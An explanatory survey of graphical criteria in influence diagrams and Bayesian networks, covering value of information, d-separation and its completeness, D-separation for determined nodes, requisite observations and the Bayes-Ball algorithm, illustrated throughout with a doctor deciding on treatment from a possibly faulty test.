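# Graphical tests for which information matters to which decision in influence diagrams

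## Influence diagrams and the value of information (1966–1986)

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for uncertain events, choices and payoffs, and its arrows show which of these bear directly on which. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, decision analysts of the Stanford school, introduced it in the 1970s so that people could write a problem down before trying to solve it. Later researchers found that the arrows alone, without probabilities, are often enough to determine which observations a decision-maker can safely ignore. A rule for determining this from the arrows is called a graphical criterion. Related criteria for games identify the other players whose plans a player must know before choosing.

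A decision maker can usually investigate many things before choosing, but most of them take time or money. Calculating the exact value of each observation requires a full numerical model, which nobody has at the start of an analysis. Useless observations are a burden even when they are free, because a plan must specify a choice for every combination of observed values. A yes-or-no decision that follows three yes-or-no facts must cover 8 cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible plans. Without one of those facts, there are only 4 cases and 16 plans. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, list this saving first among their reasons for judging observations from the graph. They also mention fairness, since good performance can't justify using applicants' gender if the graph shows that a recruiter can do as well as possible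 without it.

### From trees to diagrams

The older method was the decision tree, which branches at every event and every choice, so each path from root to leaf is one complete sequence of events and choices. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, works through a medical case with four two-valued variables: a disease, a pathological state it causes, a symptom of that state, and the choice to treat. The tree for this case has 16 paths. With n such variables a tree has 2ⁿ paths, and Shenoy considers a problem with 50 variables computationally infeasible.

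Besides being large, a decision tree has to list events in the order the decision-maker learns of them. Shenoy's physician sees the symptom first, so the tree needs the probability of the disease given the symptom, but medical knowledge usually gives the probability of the symptom given the disease. The analyst must first convert these probabilities with Bayes' rule before drawing the tree. An influence diagram of the same case has five nodes and uses the probabilities in the form the physician already has.

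Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, no journal printed their founding manuscript until 2005, and interested readers had to track down a 1981 technical report. Howard and Matheson did include the manuscript in a collection they edited, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

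### The parts of a diagram

An influence diagram is built on a directed acyclic graph, in which each arrow runs from a parent to its child. A path is a chain of arrows joining two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. In a directed path, they all point the same way. A node's descendants are the nodes it can reach by a directed path. "Acyclic" means that no directed path leads from a node back to itself.

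Nodes come in three types, and what an arrow means depends on the type of node it enters.

- Chance nodes (circles or ovals) are uncertain events. The arrows into one come from the variables on which its probabilities depend.
- Decision nodes (rectangles) are choices. An arrow into one is an information link, and the node it comes from is an observation: the decision-maker knows its value when choosing.
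- Utility nodes (often diamonds) are payoffs. The arrows into one come from the variables that fix the size of the payoff.

One example will serve throughout. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient (D). The patient has a disease (H) with probability 0.5. A test (T) gives the patient's true state unless the batch of test kits is faulty (B), in which case it gives the opposite. The batch is faulty with probability 0.2. A printer makes a paper copy (R) of the test result. The payoff (U) is 1 if the doctor treats a sick patient or leaves a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. The arrows are H → T, B → T, T → R, H → U and D → U, plus an information link into D from each variable the doctor observes.

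The missing arrows matter at least as much as those present. The lack of an arrow from H to D means that the doctor does not see the disease directly, though the test may allow a good guess. Between chance nodes, a missing arrow is a claim of independence. As Howard and Matheson state it, once the values of a node's parents are known, its other non-descendants make no further difference to its probabilities. The copy R depends on T, so once T is known, whether the patient is ill or the batch faulty makes no difference to R.

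Mistakes about such claims can be expensive. Shachter recalls in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that for years the accepted model of contract bidding assumed a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. The error stayed hidden in the mathematics until 1971, when three analysts studied bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases. Winning an auction is evidence that the winner bid too much, which the old model did not take into account.

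None of this requires the arrows to show causes. Howard and Matheson are explicit that the arrows into a chance node record a somewhat arbitrary order of conditioning, which Bayes' rule can change. Nor does a diagram have to describe one person with a perfect memory. Theirs could also represent several decision-makers who share the same beliefs but observe different things, which an ordinary decision tree cannot do. (The assumption that each decision sees all that came before it, "no forgetting", was an extra condition that they placed on some diagrams.)

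### What an observation is worth

A decision rule gives a choice, possibly a random one, for each possible observation at one decision. A policy has one rule for every decision. The doctor makes only one decision, so here a policy is just a rule, such as "treat if the test is positive". Once a policy π is in place every node has its probabilities, and the expected utility is the average payoff under them. For the doctor it is

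EU(π) = Σ P(h) P(b) P(t | h, b) P(r | t) π(d | what the doctor sees) u(h, d),

where the sum runs over all values of the five variables. If a diagram has several utility nodes, their payoffs are simply added, and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected total as large as possible.

Howard had supplied the other ingredient in 1966, before there were any diagrams. To value a piece of information, solve the problem twice, once with it and once without, and subtract. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, write the definition, which they credit to Howard, as a difference of two maxima:

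value of X for D = max EU(π) with the link X → D − max EU(π) without it.

All other observations stay the same. Each maximum is taken over the policies available in its own diagram, so the decision-maker may adopt a completely different plan when the link is removed. An observation is material if its value is positive. To value a variable the decision-maker does not yet observe, one adds the link and applies the same definition, provided that the variable is not a descendant of the decision. For example, a patient's recovery after treatment cannot inform the choice of treatment, and a link from recovery to that choice would create a cycle in the graph.

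For a lone decision-maker, the value of information is never negative. As Shachter explains, a free observation lets the decision-maker choose differently in different cases, but they can always choose as before. The value is positive only if the observation would change some choice for the better, and even an observation that seems very informative can be worth little. In Shenoy's medical example, the pathological state has a probability of 0.49 when the symptom is present and 0.09 when it is absent. The best policy is to treat exactly when the symptom appears, which gives an expected utility of 7.988. With the same numbers, a physician who never checks for the symptom and never treats gets 7.94, so observing the symptom adds less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10.

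These values are in units of utility. Howard measured the value of information as the most one should pay for it, and the two measures can rank two sources differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that, within a single problem with money payoffs, they rank sources alike only when the utility function is linear or exponential. The two measures still agree on whether an observation is worth anything at all, as long as more money is always better.

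### The doctor's numbers

| The doctor sees | A best rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | always treat | 0.5 |
| B | always treat | 0.5 |
| T | follow the test | 0.8 |
| R | follow the copy | 0.8 |
| T and R | follow the test | 0.8 |
| T and B | follow the test if the batch is good, do the opposite if it is faulty | 1.0 |

Without any information, the doctor is right half the time, whatever the decision rule. Knowing only whether the batch is faulty does not help, since that has no bearing on who is ill. With only the test result, the doctor is right by following it whenever the batch is good, which has probability 0.8. With both, the doctor is always right, because the doctor knows when the result is reversed and can correct for it.

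The third row also shows how to solve a diagram directly, without first converting it to a decision tree. Shenoy credits Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter with the first methods for doing this; Shachter's paper came out in 1986. The nodes are removed one at a time. For the doctor who sees only T, the copy R has no outgoing arrows and does not enter the payoff, so it can be removed immediately. Summing over B leaves a test that is right with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule then reverses the arrow H → T, giving each result probability 0.5 and the patient's true state a 0.8 probability of matching it. Averaging over H gives an expected payoff of 0.8 for following the result and 0.2 for going against it. Taking the larger value removes D, and averaging over T leaves 0.8.

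B is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to a doctor who sees nothing else, and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 to one who already has the test result, T. R, the copy, is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to a doctor without T and nothing to a doctor with it. The value of an observation therefore depends on what else the decision-maker sees, and we can't say whether the batch matters until we know what that is.

It follows that two observations together need not be worth the sum of their separate values. T and B are worth 0.3 and 0 separately but 0.5 together. The joint value can also be less than the sum, as in Howard and Matheson's example of a decision-maker who may ban, restrict or permit a chemical that might cause cancer. Perfect knowledge of how carcinogenic it is would be worth $1.1 million and perfect knowledge of human exposure $0.4 million, but knowing both is worth less than $1.5 million because the two are partly redundant.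 The doctor's test result T and its copy R are an extreme case, since each is worth nothing once the other is available. Dropping both would lose 0.3, so observations that can each be dropped without loss cannot always be dropped together.

### Judging from the graph alone

All these values were calculated from the probabilities, but some follow from the arrows alone. All the information in R comes from T, so a doctor who has the test result gains nothing from the copy, however accurate the printer is and however common the disease. But the value of T to a doctor who already has R is zero only because the printer never errs. If it garbled one result in ten, the copy would match the disease with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and seeing the original as well would be worth 0.06.

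A model on the graph is any full specification of possible values, probabilities and payoffs that respects the arrows. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a graph admits value of information for X if X has positive value in at least one model on that graph. With T observed, the doctor's graph admits value of information for B, because B has a value of 0.2 in the model above. It does not admit value of information for R.

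A test that looks only at the graph is sound if whatever it rules out is irrelevant in every model on that graph, and complete if whatever it does not rule out matters in at least one such model. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A test that never rules anything out is sound, and one that rules out everything is complete because it leaves nothing that could be a counterexample. Achieving both is hard because the test must rule out exactly what the graph alone guarantees is irrelevant.

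Carey and colleagues give a simple rule that is sound but not complete. If no directed path leads from a decision to a payoff, none of the decision's observations is material, because the choice doesn't affect any payoff. The rule doesn't cover a graph with just two arrows, one from an observation to a decision and one from the decision to the payoff. The observation is worthless in every model with this graph, because it has no connection with the payoff once the choice is fixed. The rule also fails to rule out R in the doctor's problem, where D does lead to U. A better test has to check whether an observation gives information about the payoff beyond what the other observations give. The usual tool for this is d-separation, a way of reading independence off the paths in a graph.

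Even a sound and complete test gives a weaker guarantee about the variables it does not rule out. Shachter shows this for graphs of chance events, where one can be sure that some variables must be irrelevant but only that others might be relevant. A variable that the test rules out is irrelevant in every model with that graph, but one that it leaves in is only certain to matter in some model, which need not be the doctor's. For example, if faulty batches never occurred, B would be worth nothing once T was known, even though the graph would have the same arrows.

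A subtler case shows why completeness is hard to prove. Suppose that a faulty batch gives a random result instead of the reversed one. After a positive test the probability of disease is 0.9, and learning B moves it to 1 or to 0.5. But a doctor who follows the test regardless is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and knowing about the batch gives no better rule, so B is informative but has no value for the decision. Everitt and colleagues stress that an open connection in the graph means that the payoff may depend on the observation, not that the best attainable payoff will rise. To prove a graphical test complete, one has to construct, for each observation the test does not rule out, a model in which seeing that observation changes what the decision-maker does and improves the result.

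## Reading independence off a graph by d-separation (1986–1990)

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted machines to reason from uncertain evidence. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) noted that most people hesitate to put a number on a probability but can easily say whether one fact bears on another. A sensible model would therefore record the dependences first, as a graph, and add the numbers later. Pearl's graphs, known as Bayesian or belief networks, are influence diagrams with only chance nodes. Most later criteria for decisions rest on d-separation, the test Pearl devised for these graphs.

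### From a graph to a distribution

Any joint distribution is a product of conditional probabilities. One puts the variables in some order and conditions each on all those before it. For the doctor's four chance variables, in the order H, B, T, R, this gives

P(h, b, t, r) = P(h) P(b | h) P(t | h, b) P(r | h, b, t).

The graph shortens the factors, because each variable needs only its parents:

P(h, b, t, r) = P(h) P(b) P(t | h, b) P(r | t).

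A distribution factorises over the graph if P(x₁, …, xₙ) is the product of the terms P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ). Each term is a probability table for one node. The doctor's full joint table has 15 free numbers, while the four node tables have 8 in total. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, while their joint table has about a billion.

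The small tables can't contradict each other, either. Pearl showed that if each one contains proper probabilities, their product is a valid distribution, and the conditional probabilities computed from it match the ones the modeller put in. Other ways of splitting up the numbers lack this property. For example, if the modeller specifies joint probabilities for each pair among three variables, normally no distribution fits all three pairs.

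X and Y are independent given Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for all values with P(z) > 0. A missing arrow shortens a factor, and the shorter factor expresses an independence. For instance, writing P(b) for P(b | h) makes the batch independent of the disease. A factorisation therefore amounts to a short list of independences, one per node, as Geiger and Pearl (1990) explain in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks*. The list implies many other independences, which would be slow to derive by algebra but which d-separation finds by following paths in the graph.

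The order of the variables affects how many independences the graph shows. In Pearl's example, a detector goes off if any of n independent coins lands heads. With the coins first, the graph has n arrows, one from each coin to the detector. With the detector first, the graph needs an arrow between every pair of nodes. Both graphs fit the same distribution, but only the first shows that the coins are independent.

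### Chains, forks and colliders

A path can run through a node in three ways. In the chain H → T → R, the disease affects the copy through the test result. A positive copy raises the probability of disease from 0.5 to 0.8. If the doctor already knows T, the copy does not change the probability of disease any further, because summing the product above over b and dividing by P(t) gives P(h, r | t) = P(h | t) P(r | t). A chain carries dependence until someone observes its middle node, which blocks the path.

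A fork works the same way. Suppose the test result goes to two printers, each independently garbling one result in ten, so that R₁ ← T → R₂. A positive copy from one printer raises the probability that the other copy is positive from 0.5 to 0.82, because they share a source. If the doctor knows that the test was positive, the second printer gives a positive copy with probability 0.9, whatever the first one printed.

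At a collider, such as T on the path H → T ← B, the reverse holds. Summing the product over t and r leaves P(h) P(b), so the disease and the batch are independent while T is unknown. After a positive test, though, the probability of disease is 0.8, and learning about the batch changes it to 1 if the batch is good or to 0 if it is faulty. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988) gives an everyday example in which rain and a broken pipe can each wet the pavement, and neither makes the other more likely. But someone who finds the pavement wet and then learns that the pipe is broken has less reason to think it rained, because the broken pipe explains away the evidence for rain.

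Observing a descendant of a collider also opens the path. In Geiger and Pearl's story, hearing that somebody slipped and broke a leg is enough, since that suggests a wet pavement. For the doctor, observing an exact copy R has the same effect as observing T itself. An unreliable copy has a weaker effect. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, the probability of disease after a positive copy is 0.74, which changes to 0.9 on learning that the batch is good and to 0.1 on learning that it is faulty.

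To block a chain or a fork, one has to observe the middle node itself, not just one of its descendants. A doctor who has seen one garbled copy of T still isn't sure of T, so a second copy still gives some information about the disease.

### The definition

Pearl stated the full test in 1986 as a rule about pairs of neighbouring links. By the time of Verma and Pearl (1988), *Causal Networks*, it had its present name, in which the d stands for "directional". Let X, Y and Z be sets of nodes with no members in common. Z blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

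- some node on the path is in Z and is not a collider on that path;
- some collider on the path is outside Z, and so are all of its descendants.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between a node in X and a node in Y. Whether a node is a collider depends on the path. For example, T is a collider on H → T ← B but not on H → T → R.

For the doctor's four chance nodes, with an accurate printer, the test gives these results:

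| Pair | Known | Path | In the doctor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and B | nothing | blocked at the collider T | independent |
| H and B | T | active | dependent |
| H and B | R | active, since R is a descendant of T | dependent |
| H and R | nothing | active | dependent |
| H and R | T | blocked at T | independent |
| B and R | nothing | active | independent |

The last row is not a mistake, and the completeness theorem below explains it.

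When more than one path connects two variables, each path must be checked. In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pearl (2019) uses the example of a garden where the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, either of which can wet the grass and make it slippery. Two paths connect sprinkler and rain, one through the season (a fork) and one through the wet grass (a collider). Knowing the season blocks the fork, and the collider is already blocked, so sprinkler and rain are independent given the season. If we also learn that the grass is slippery, the path through the collider opens and the two become dependent again.

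A large graph may have too many paths to list, so Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, give an algorithm that avoids listing them. It first marks every node that is in Z or has a descendant in Z. It then spreads outwards from X one link at a time, continuing from one link to the next only where the rules let dependence through. The running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Shachter (1998), in *Bayes-Ball*, later simplified the search.

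The statistician Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues gave an equivalent test that needs no rule about colliders at the final step. The test first deletes every node that is neither in X, Y or Z nor an ancestor of a node in them. It then links any two nodes with a common child that is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and removes the arrowheads. Z d-separates X from Y exactly when every remaining route between them goes through Z. For H and B with nothing known, the test deletes T and R, which leaves no route. If R is known, T and R stay, and the test links H and B directly because both are parents of T.

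### What the test guarantees

Verma and Pearl proved that d-separation is sound: if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises over the graph. Their proof needs only four rules, each of which holds with Z known throughout:

- If X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X.
- If X is independent of Y and W together, it is independent of Y alone.
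- If X is independent of Y and W together, it is still independent of W after one learns Y.
- If X is independent of Y, and of W once Y is known, it is independent of Y and W together.

The proof adds the nodes one at a time, each after its parents, and assumes at each step that the test is correct for the graph so far. The new node has no children yet, and the factorisation requires only that its parents screen it off from the other earlier nodes. Observing the new node can only open paths, since every arrow at it points inwards. These facts and the four rules together yield every separation in the enlarged graph. Because the argument uses no other property of probability, it also covers other relations that obey the rules, such as partial correlation.

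Geiger and Pearl proved the converse, completeness, in 1988. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, at least one distribution on the graph makes them dependent given Z. Their proof constructs such a distribution from an active path with as few colliders as possible, together with a directed path from each collider to its nearest descendant in Z. They discard every other link by choosing probabilities under which the child does not depend on that parent, so the result is still a distribution on the original graph. They give the remaining variables a joint normal distribution in which the correlation between two nodes is ρ to the power of the number of links between them, or zero if every path between them contains a collider.

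For H and B with only R known, the remaining links are H → T ← B and T → R. H and B have correlation 0, and each has correlation ρ² with R. Their partial correlation given R is therefore −ρ⁴/(1 − ρ⁴), which is nonzero unless ρ = 0. So H and B are dependent given R in this distribution, and no sound test can classify them as independent.

Geiger and Pearl then showed that a single distribution can contain all the dependences. They built one distribution for each dependence and gave every variable a component from each. An independence holds in the combined distribution only if it holds in all the components, so the combined distribution has exactly the independences that d-separation finds. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) proved that d-separation also coincides with a kind of separation defined over all the functions that could determine the nodes' values.

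Completeness guarantees only that d-connected variables are dependent in some distribution on the graph. Shachter's counterexample to dependence in every distribution is a contest in which two coin flips determine whether a player wins a prize, so an arrow runs from each coin to the prize. Suppose that both coins are fair and the player wins if they match. Seeing how one coin lands leaves the chance of winning at 0.5, so the prize is independent of each coin separately, even though each arrow is an active path. If the second coin instead lands heads with probability 0.6, the chance of winning is 0.6 after heads on the first coin and 0.4 after tails, so the prize depends on the first coin.

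The two coins together settle the prize, so it would also be wrong to infer that seeing both is useless. d-separation never leads to this error. Shachter points out that a node d-separated from each of several others is d-separated from all of them together, whereas independences that hold only because of particular numbers may not combine this way.

The doctor's model contains the same coincidence. If the disease has probability p, a positive result has probability p with a good batch and 1 − p with a faulty one. These probabilities are equal only when p = 0.5, which is why B and R were independent in the last row of the table. If the disease instead affected one patient in ten, the graph would be the same, but a positive result would raise the probability of a faulty batch from 0.2 to about 0.69.

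Meek (1995) proved in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* that such coincidences are rare. An independence that the graph does not imply requires the entries in the probability tables to satisfy a polynomial equation, such as p = 1 − p here, and the solutions have zero volume in the space of possible tables. Tables drawn at random from a smooth distribution would therefore almost never produce one. Meek's proof covers variables with finitely many values, which Geiger and Pearl's normal distributions did not cover.

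This is less reassuring than it sounds, since people don't choose probabilities at random. Someone might well design a contest with fair coins and a prize for matching. Near-independence matters too, and Meek suggests it is the more interesting problem for anyone learning a graph from data. With p = 0.49, the test result does depend on the batch, but a positive result has probability 0.49 in one case and 0.51 in the other, a difference that would be hard to detect and rarely worth knowing.

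Reversing an arrow can leave the possible distributions unchanged. Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire, for example, fit exactly the same ones, as Pearl notes. What a causal reading adds is a claim about interventions: putting out the fire stops the smoke, but clearing the smoke does not stop the fire. To predict the effect of an intervention, one deletes the arrows into the variable and sets its value by hand. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season, while turning it on oneself is evidence of nothing about the season. (Structural causal models, which compute each variable from its parents and a random disturbance, make this exact.)

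### Nodes fixed by their parents

Sometimes the modeller knows something the arrows don't show, such as that T is a function of H and B in the doctor's case. If the doctor in the example with two unreliable printers knows H and B but hasn't seen T, the path R₁ ← T → R₂ is active under d-separation because T is not observed. But H and B determine T, so the two copies must be independent given H and B. d-separation does not detect this independence because it has to allow for every distribution on the graph, including those where the test makes random errors.

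Geiger, Verma and Pearl dealt with such cases in the journal *Networks* in 1990 using a version they called D-separation (with a capital D). It requires a list of the nodes that are functions of their parents. A set Z determines its own members and, step by step, any listed node whose parents it determines. A path is active if every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and Z determines none of the path's other nodes, including its two ends. In the example, H and B determine T, so the path between the copies is inactive.

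An earlier summary, *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* by Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), states the extra condition more broadly, forbidding determined nodes anywhere on the path. If Z determines its own members, this wording would close every observed collider, including T on the path H → T ← B. Shachter avoids the problem by applying the condition only to non-colliders. The criterion is still in use, and *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proves three formulations of it equivalent.

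D-separation, with a capital D, is sound and complete for distributions in which every listed node is a function of its parents. It finds more independences than d-separation because they need to hold in fewer distributions. But it uses only the fact that a node is a function of its parents, not which function it is. Adding the prize to the list would not show that it is independent of each fair coin, since that depends on the matching rule and the coins' probabilities. The extension is useful for decisions because a doctor who follows a fixed, non-random rule makes the treatment a function of the observations.

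### Whose probabilities matter

Before asking an expert for dozens of probabilities, an analyst would like to know which of them will affect the answer. This is different from asking which variables are worth observing. The doctor needs only the table for H to find the probability of disease before any test. The test's reliability doesn't affect that probability, although observing the test's result would change it.

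Geiger and colleagues answer both questions with the same test. They give each node a new parent that stands for the unknown contents of its probability table. The factorisation still holds, because the node's probabilities can depend on this parent as on any other. If the available evidence d-separates the added parent from the variable in question, the table cannot affect the answer; otherwise it might. Shachter calls a node whose table might matter a requisite probability node.

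Suppose the doctor wants the probability of disease given T. The parent added to B has an active path, B → T ← H, because T is known. The parents added to T and H also have active paths. But the path from the parent added to R is blocked because R is an unobserved collider, so the doctor can ignore the printer's error rate. If the doctor sees R instead of T, all four tables matter. Because d-separation is complete, the graph alone gives no grounds for leaving out any table this test selects.

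Shachter had already published an algorithm for finding the necessary tables in 1988. Geiger and colleagues objected that it did not distinguish between which tables are needed and which observations could change the answer. In their example, with arrows 1 → 3, 1 → 4 and 2 → 4, the probability of node 3 can be computed without the tables for 2 and 4. Shachter's algorithm correctly discards both tables, but it does not show that observing 4 could change the answer while observing 2 could not.

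Shachter in turn found a flaw in how a 1990 algorithm of Geiger's handled determined nodes. The algorithm treats the parents it adds as unobserved, which introduces uncertainty that was not there before. Suppose the doctor knows H, B and the second printer's copy, R₂, and wants to predict R₁. H and B determine T, so the second printer's error rate is irrelevant. But once T has an unobserved extra parent, H and B no longer determine it. This opens the path from the parent added to R₂ through T to R₁, and the test wrongly keeps the second printer's table. Shachter instead treats the added parents as observed and checks whether observing each one could change the answer, given everything else.

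The same device works for decisions. A decision's probability table is its decision rule, so a parent added to a decision node can represent the choice of rule.

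## Which observations a decision-maker with full memory needs (1986–1999)

The doctor in the running example makes only one choice. Many problems involve a series of choices, and early influence diagrams usually assumed that the decision-maker remembers everything along the way. Under this assumption, known as no forgetting or perfect recall, each decision sees all of the agent's earlier decisions and everything the agent knew when making them. Let Wₖ be the chance variables that the agent observes between decisions Dₖ₋₁ and Dₖ. The information available at Dₖ is then

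I(Dₖ) = I(Dₖ₋₁) ∪ {Dₖ₋₁} ∪ Wₖ.

A decision-maker with full memory forgets nothing, so each rule has to cover more cases than the one before. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Decision Problems with Limited Information*, give the example of a breeder who tests a pig for disease every month and then decides whether to treat it. With yes-or-no tests and treatments, the third month's rule depends on three test results and two earlier treatments, which makes 2⁵ = 32 cases. The twelfth month's rule depends on 23 such facts, which makes more than eight million cases. The usual solution method puts all the tests and treatments into one table, so adding months soon makes the problem too large to solve.

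But the breeder can't ignore all past information. In the version with three treatment decisions, the best rule for the final decision is to treat if the latest test is positive or if both earlier tests were, because old results are still evidence about the pig's health today. The breeder needs a way to identify which past information no longer matters, preferably before filling in any tables.

### The requisite-observation test

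Researchers had partial answers by the early 1990s. *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams* (Zhang, Qi and Poole, 1993) used an earlier result of Zhang and Poole to identify information links that can be removed without changing the problem. In its oil prospector example, the graph alone shows that perfect knowledge of the seismic structure has no value by the time the prospector decides how to sell the oil.

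Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) addressed the problem more generally in *A Note About Redundancy in Influence Diagrams*. They showed that redundant arrows can be hard to spot and can exponentially increase the time needed to solve a diagram. They gave a graphical criterion for finding and removing the redundant parts, which leaves a smaller diagram that still yields an optimal policy. The criterion allows several decisions but only one utility node. Lauritzen and Nilsson later stated a test that allows any number of utility nodes and coincides with Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's when there is only one.

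An observation X is nonrequisite for a decision D if D and its other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D. Writing ⊥ for "is d-separated from", with the conditioning set after the bar, the condition is

X ⊥ (utilities that are descendants of D) | {D} ∪ (observations of D other than X).

If the condition fails, X is requisite. To test a variable that the decision-maker doesn't yet observe, one first adds the information link, as when calculating the value of observing it.

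The test includes only utilities downstream of the decision because the decision can't change the others. Suppose the clinic gets a refund for every faulty batch, shown by a second utility node with an arrow from B. A doctor who sees only B then knows whether the refund is coming, but that doesn't help in deciding whether to treat the patient, because treatment doesn't affect the refund.

D belongs in the conditioning set because every observation has an arrow into D. If D were left out and had a direct effect on a payoff U, the path X → D → U would be active for every observation X, and the test would keep them all. With D held fixed, the test checks whether X gives any information about the payoff of a particular choice. Conditioning on D also opens the collider at D on a path such as X → D ← Y, but Y is another observation of D, so it is also in the set and blocks the path.

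The conditioning set includes the other observations because the usefulness of X depends on what else the decision-maker knows. It must exclude X because a node in the set blocks every path that starts from it, so every observation would appear useless if X were included.

### Why discarding is safe

The proof that the test is sound is short. Let o be the values of D's other observations. After seeing o and x, the decision-maker chooses the d that maximises the sum of E[U | d, o, x] over all utility nodes U.

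- If U is downstream of D, the d-separation gives E[U | d, o, x] = E[U | d, o], so x drops out.
- If U is not downstream of D, then E[U | d, o, x] = E[U | o, x]. Once the observations are known, the choice gives no further information about anything it doesn't affect, so d drops out.

The total therefore has the form f(d, o) + g(o, x). The d that maximises f for a given o is best for every x, so some optimal rule ignores X. Lauritzen and Nilsson compute these expectations under a rule that picks each option with equal probability, so that every d has a positive probability. Their proof holds for any fixed rules at the other decisions, so it also covers diagrams with several decisions.

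The term g(o, x) may still be large. People who know X can often predict much better how well off they will be, even if X doesn't help them decide what to do, as with the refund.

The test also rules out every observation in the two simple cases from the discussion of soundness and completeness. In one, no directed path leads from D to a payoff, so D has no downstream utilities. In the other, the graph has just two arrows, and D blocks the only path.

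### The doctor's observations

Applied to the doctor's graph, the test gives these results:

| The doctor sees | Requisite | Nonrequisite |
|---|---|---|
| B | none | B |
| T and R | T | R |
| B and R | B and R | none |
| T, B and R | T and B | R |

In the last row, B is requisite because T is an observed collider on B → T ← H → U. T is requisite because of the path T ← H → U. R is nonrequisite because every path from R to U is blocked. A path that leaves R through T is blocked at T. A path that leaves R through D is blocked at D if it continues directly to U, and at T or B if it turns back to one of them. When the doctor sees B and R but not T, B remains requisite because R is a descendant of the collider T.

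In the second row, T is worthless when the copy is accurate, but the test keeps it because the same graph also allows a printer that makes mistakes.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a procedure for running the test by hand on a small diagram. One marks D and all of D's observations except X, follows the arrows forward from D to a utility node, and then looks for a route from there to X. The route may go backward through unmarked nodes and may turn forward at any of them. Once it goes forward, it must continue until it reaches a marked node, where it turns backward. For B, with T and R marked, the route goes back from U to H, forward to T, and back to B. For R, with T and B marked, the route also gets to T but can only turn back there, so it never reaches R.

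### Bayes-Ball

A computer can run the same kind of search on a large diagram. In Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm of 1998, an imaginary ball starts at the variables of interest, as if it had just arrived from one of their children, and moves along the arrows in either direction. What happens at each node depends on the type of node and on where the ball came from:

- At an unobserved chance node, a ball from a parent passes through to all the children. A ball from a child passes through to all the parents and also bounces back to all the children.
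- At an observed node, a ball from a parent bounces back to all the parents. A ball from a child stops.
- At an unobserved node that is a fixed function of its parents, the ball passes straight through in either direction and never bounces.

The first two rules reproduce the behaviour of chains, forks and colliders. A ball that bounces from one child to another has crossed a fork, and one that bounces off an observed node from one parent to another has crossed an open collider. These rules also cover a collider with an observed descendant, because the ball runs down to the descendant, bounces off it, and comes back up through the collider to the other parent. The third rule is for nodes whose values the observations may already determine. If the known variables do determine such a node, the ball can pass up through it to reach the numbers needed to compute its value, but can't bounce off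 it to the node's other children.

The algorithm marks the top of a node when it sends the ball to the node's parents and the bottom when it sends the ball to the node's children. It never does either twice for the same node, so the ball cannot bounce between two nodes forever. When the algorithm finishes, any node with no mark on its bottom is irrelevant to the variables of interest, given what is known. A mark on top means that the node's probability table might be needed. An observed node that the ball has visited is a requisite observation, even if the ball stopped there.

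For the doctor who sees T, B and R, the ball starts at U and goes up to D and H. D counts as observed, so the ball stops there. H is unobserved and has no parents, so the ball bounces down to T, which is observed and sends it back up to H and B. The ball stops at B, and its return to H leads to no new moves. The ball has visited T and B but not R, so the doctor can ignore the copy. The marks on top are at U, H and T, so to choose a rule the doctor needs the payoffs, the frequency of the disease and the reliability of the test, but not the printer's error rate or the frequency of faulty batches. The doctor needs that last number only to know in advance how often the rule will succeed.

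The ball crosses each arrow at most once in each direction, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. After clearing every node's marks, the algorithm processes only the part of the graph that the ball reaches. Shachter considers this a modest improvement over earlier algorithms for chance variables, but the gain for decisions was larger.

### A sequence of decisions

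With several decisions, it is natural to start with the last, because its best rule doesn't depend on later choices. Shachter's version for decisions, Decision Bayes-Ball, sends the ball from the payoffs downstream of the last decision, treating that decision and everything known at the time as observed. The observations the ball visits are requisite for the last decision, and the best rule for that decision is a fixed function of them. The algorithm then moves to the previous decision, where the ball also starts from the observations it has just found, since they determine the later choice, and from any payoffs that only the earlier decision affects.

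In Shachter's example, a researcher designs an experiment, sees its result and then acts. The benefit depends on the act and on an unknown state of the world, about which the researcher already has historical data. The design has a cost and affects what the experiment can reveal. At the final decision, the ball from the benefit reaches the state and goes from there to the history, the experimental result and the design, so all three are requisite. When the algorithm moves back to the design decision, the history is requisite there too, as expected, since existing knowledge affects which experiment is worth running.

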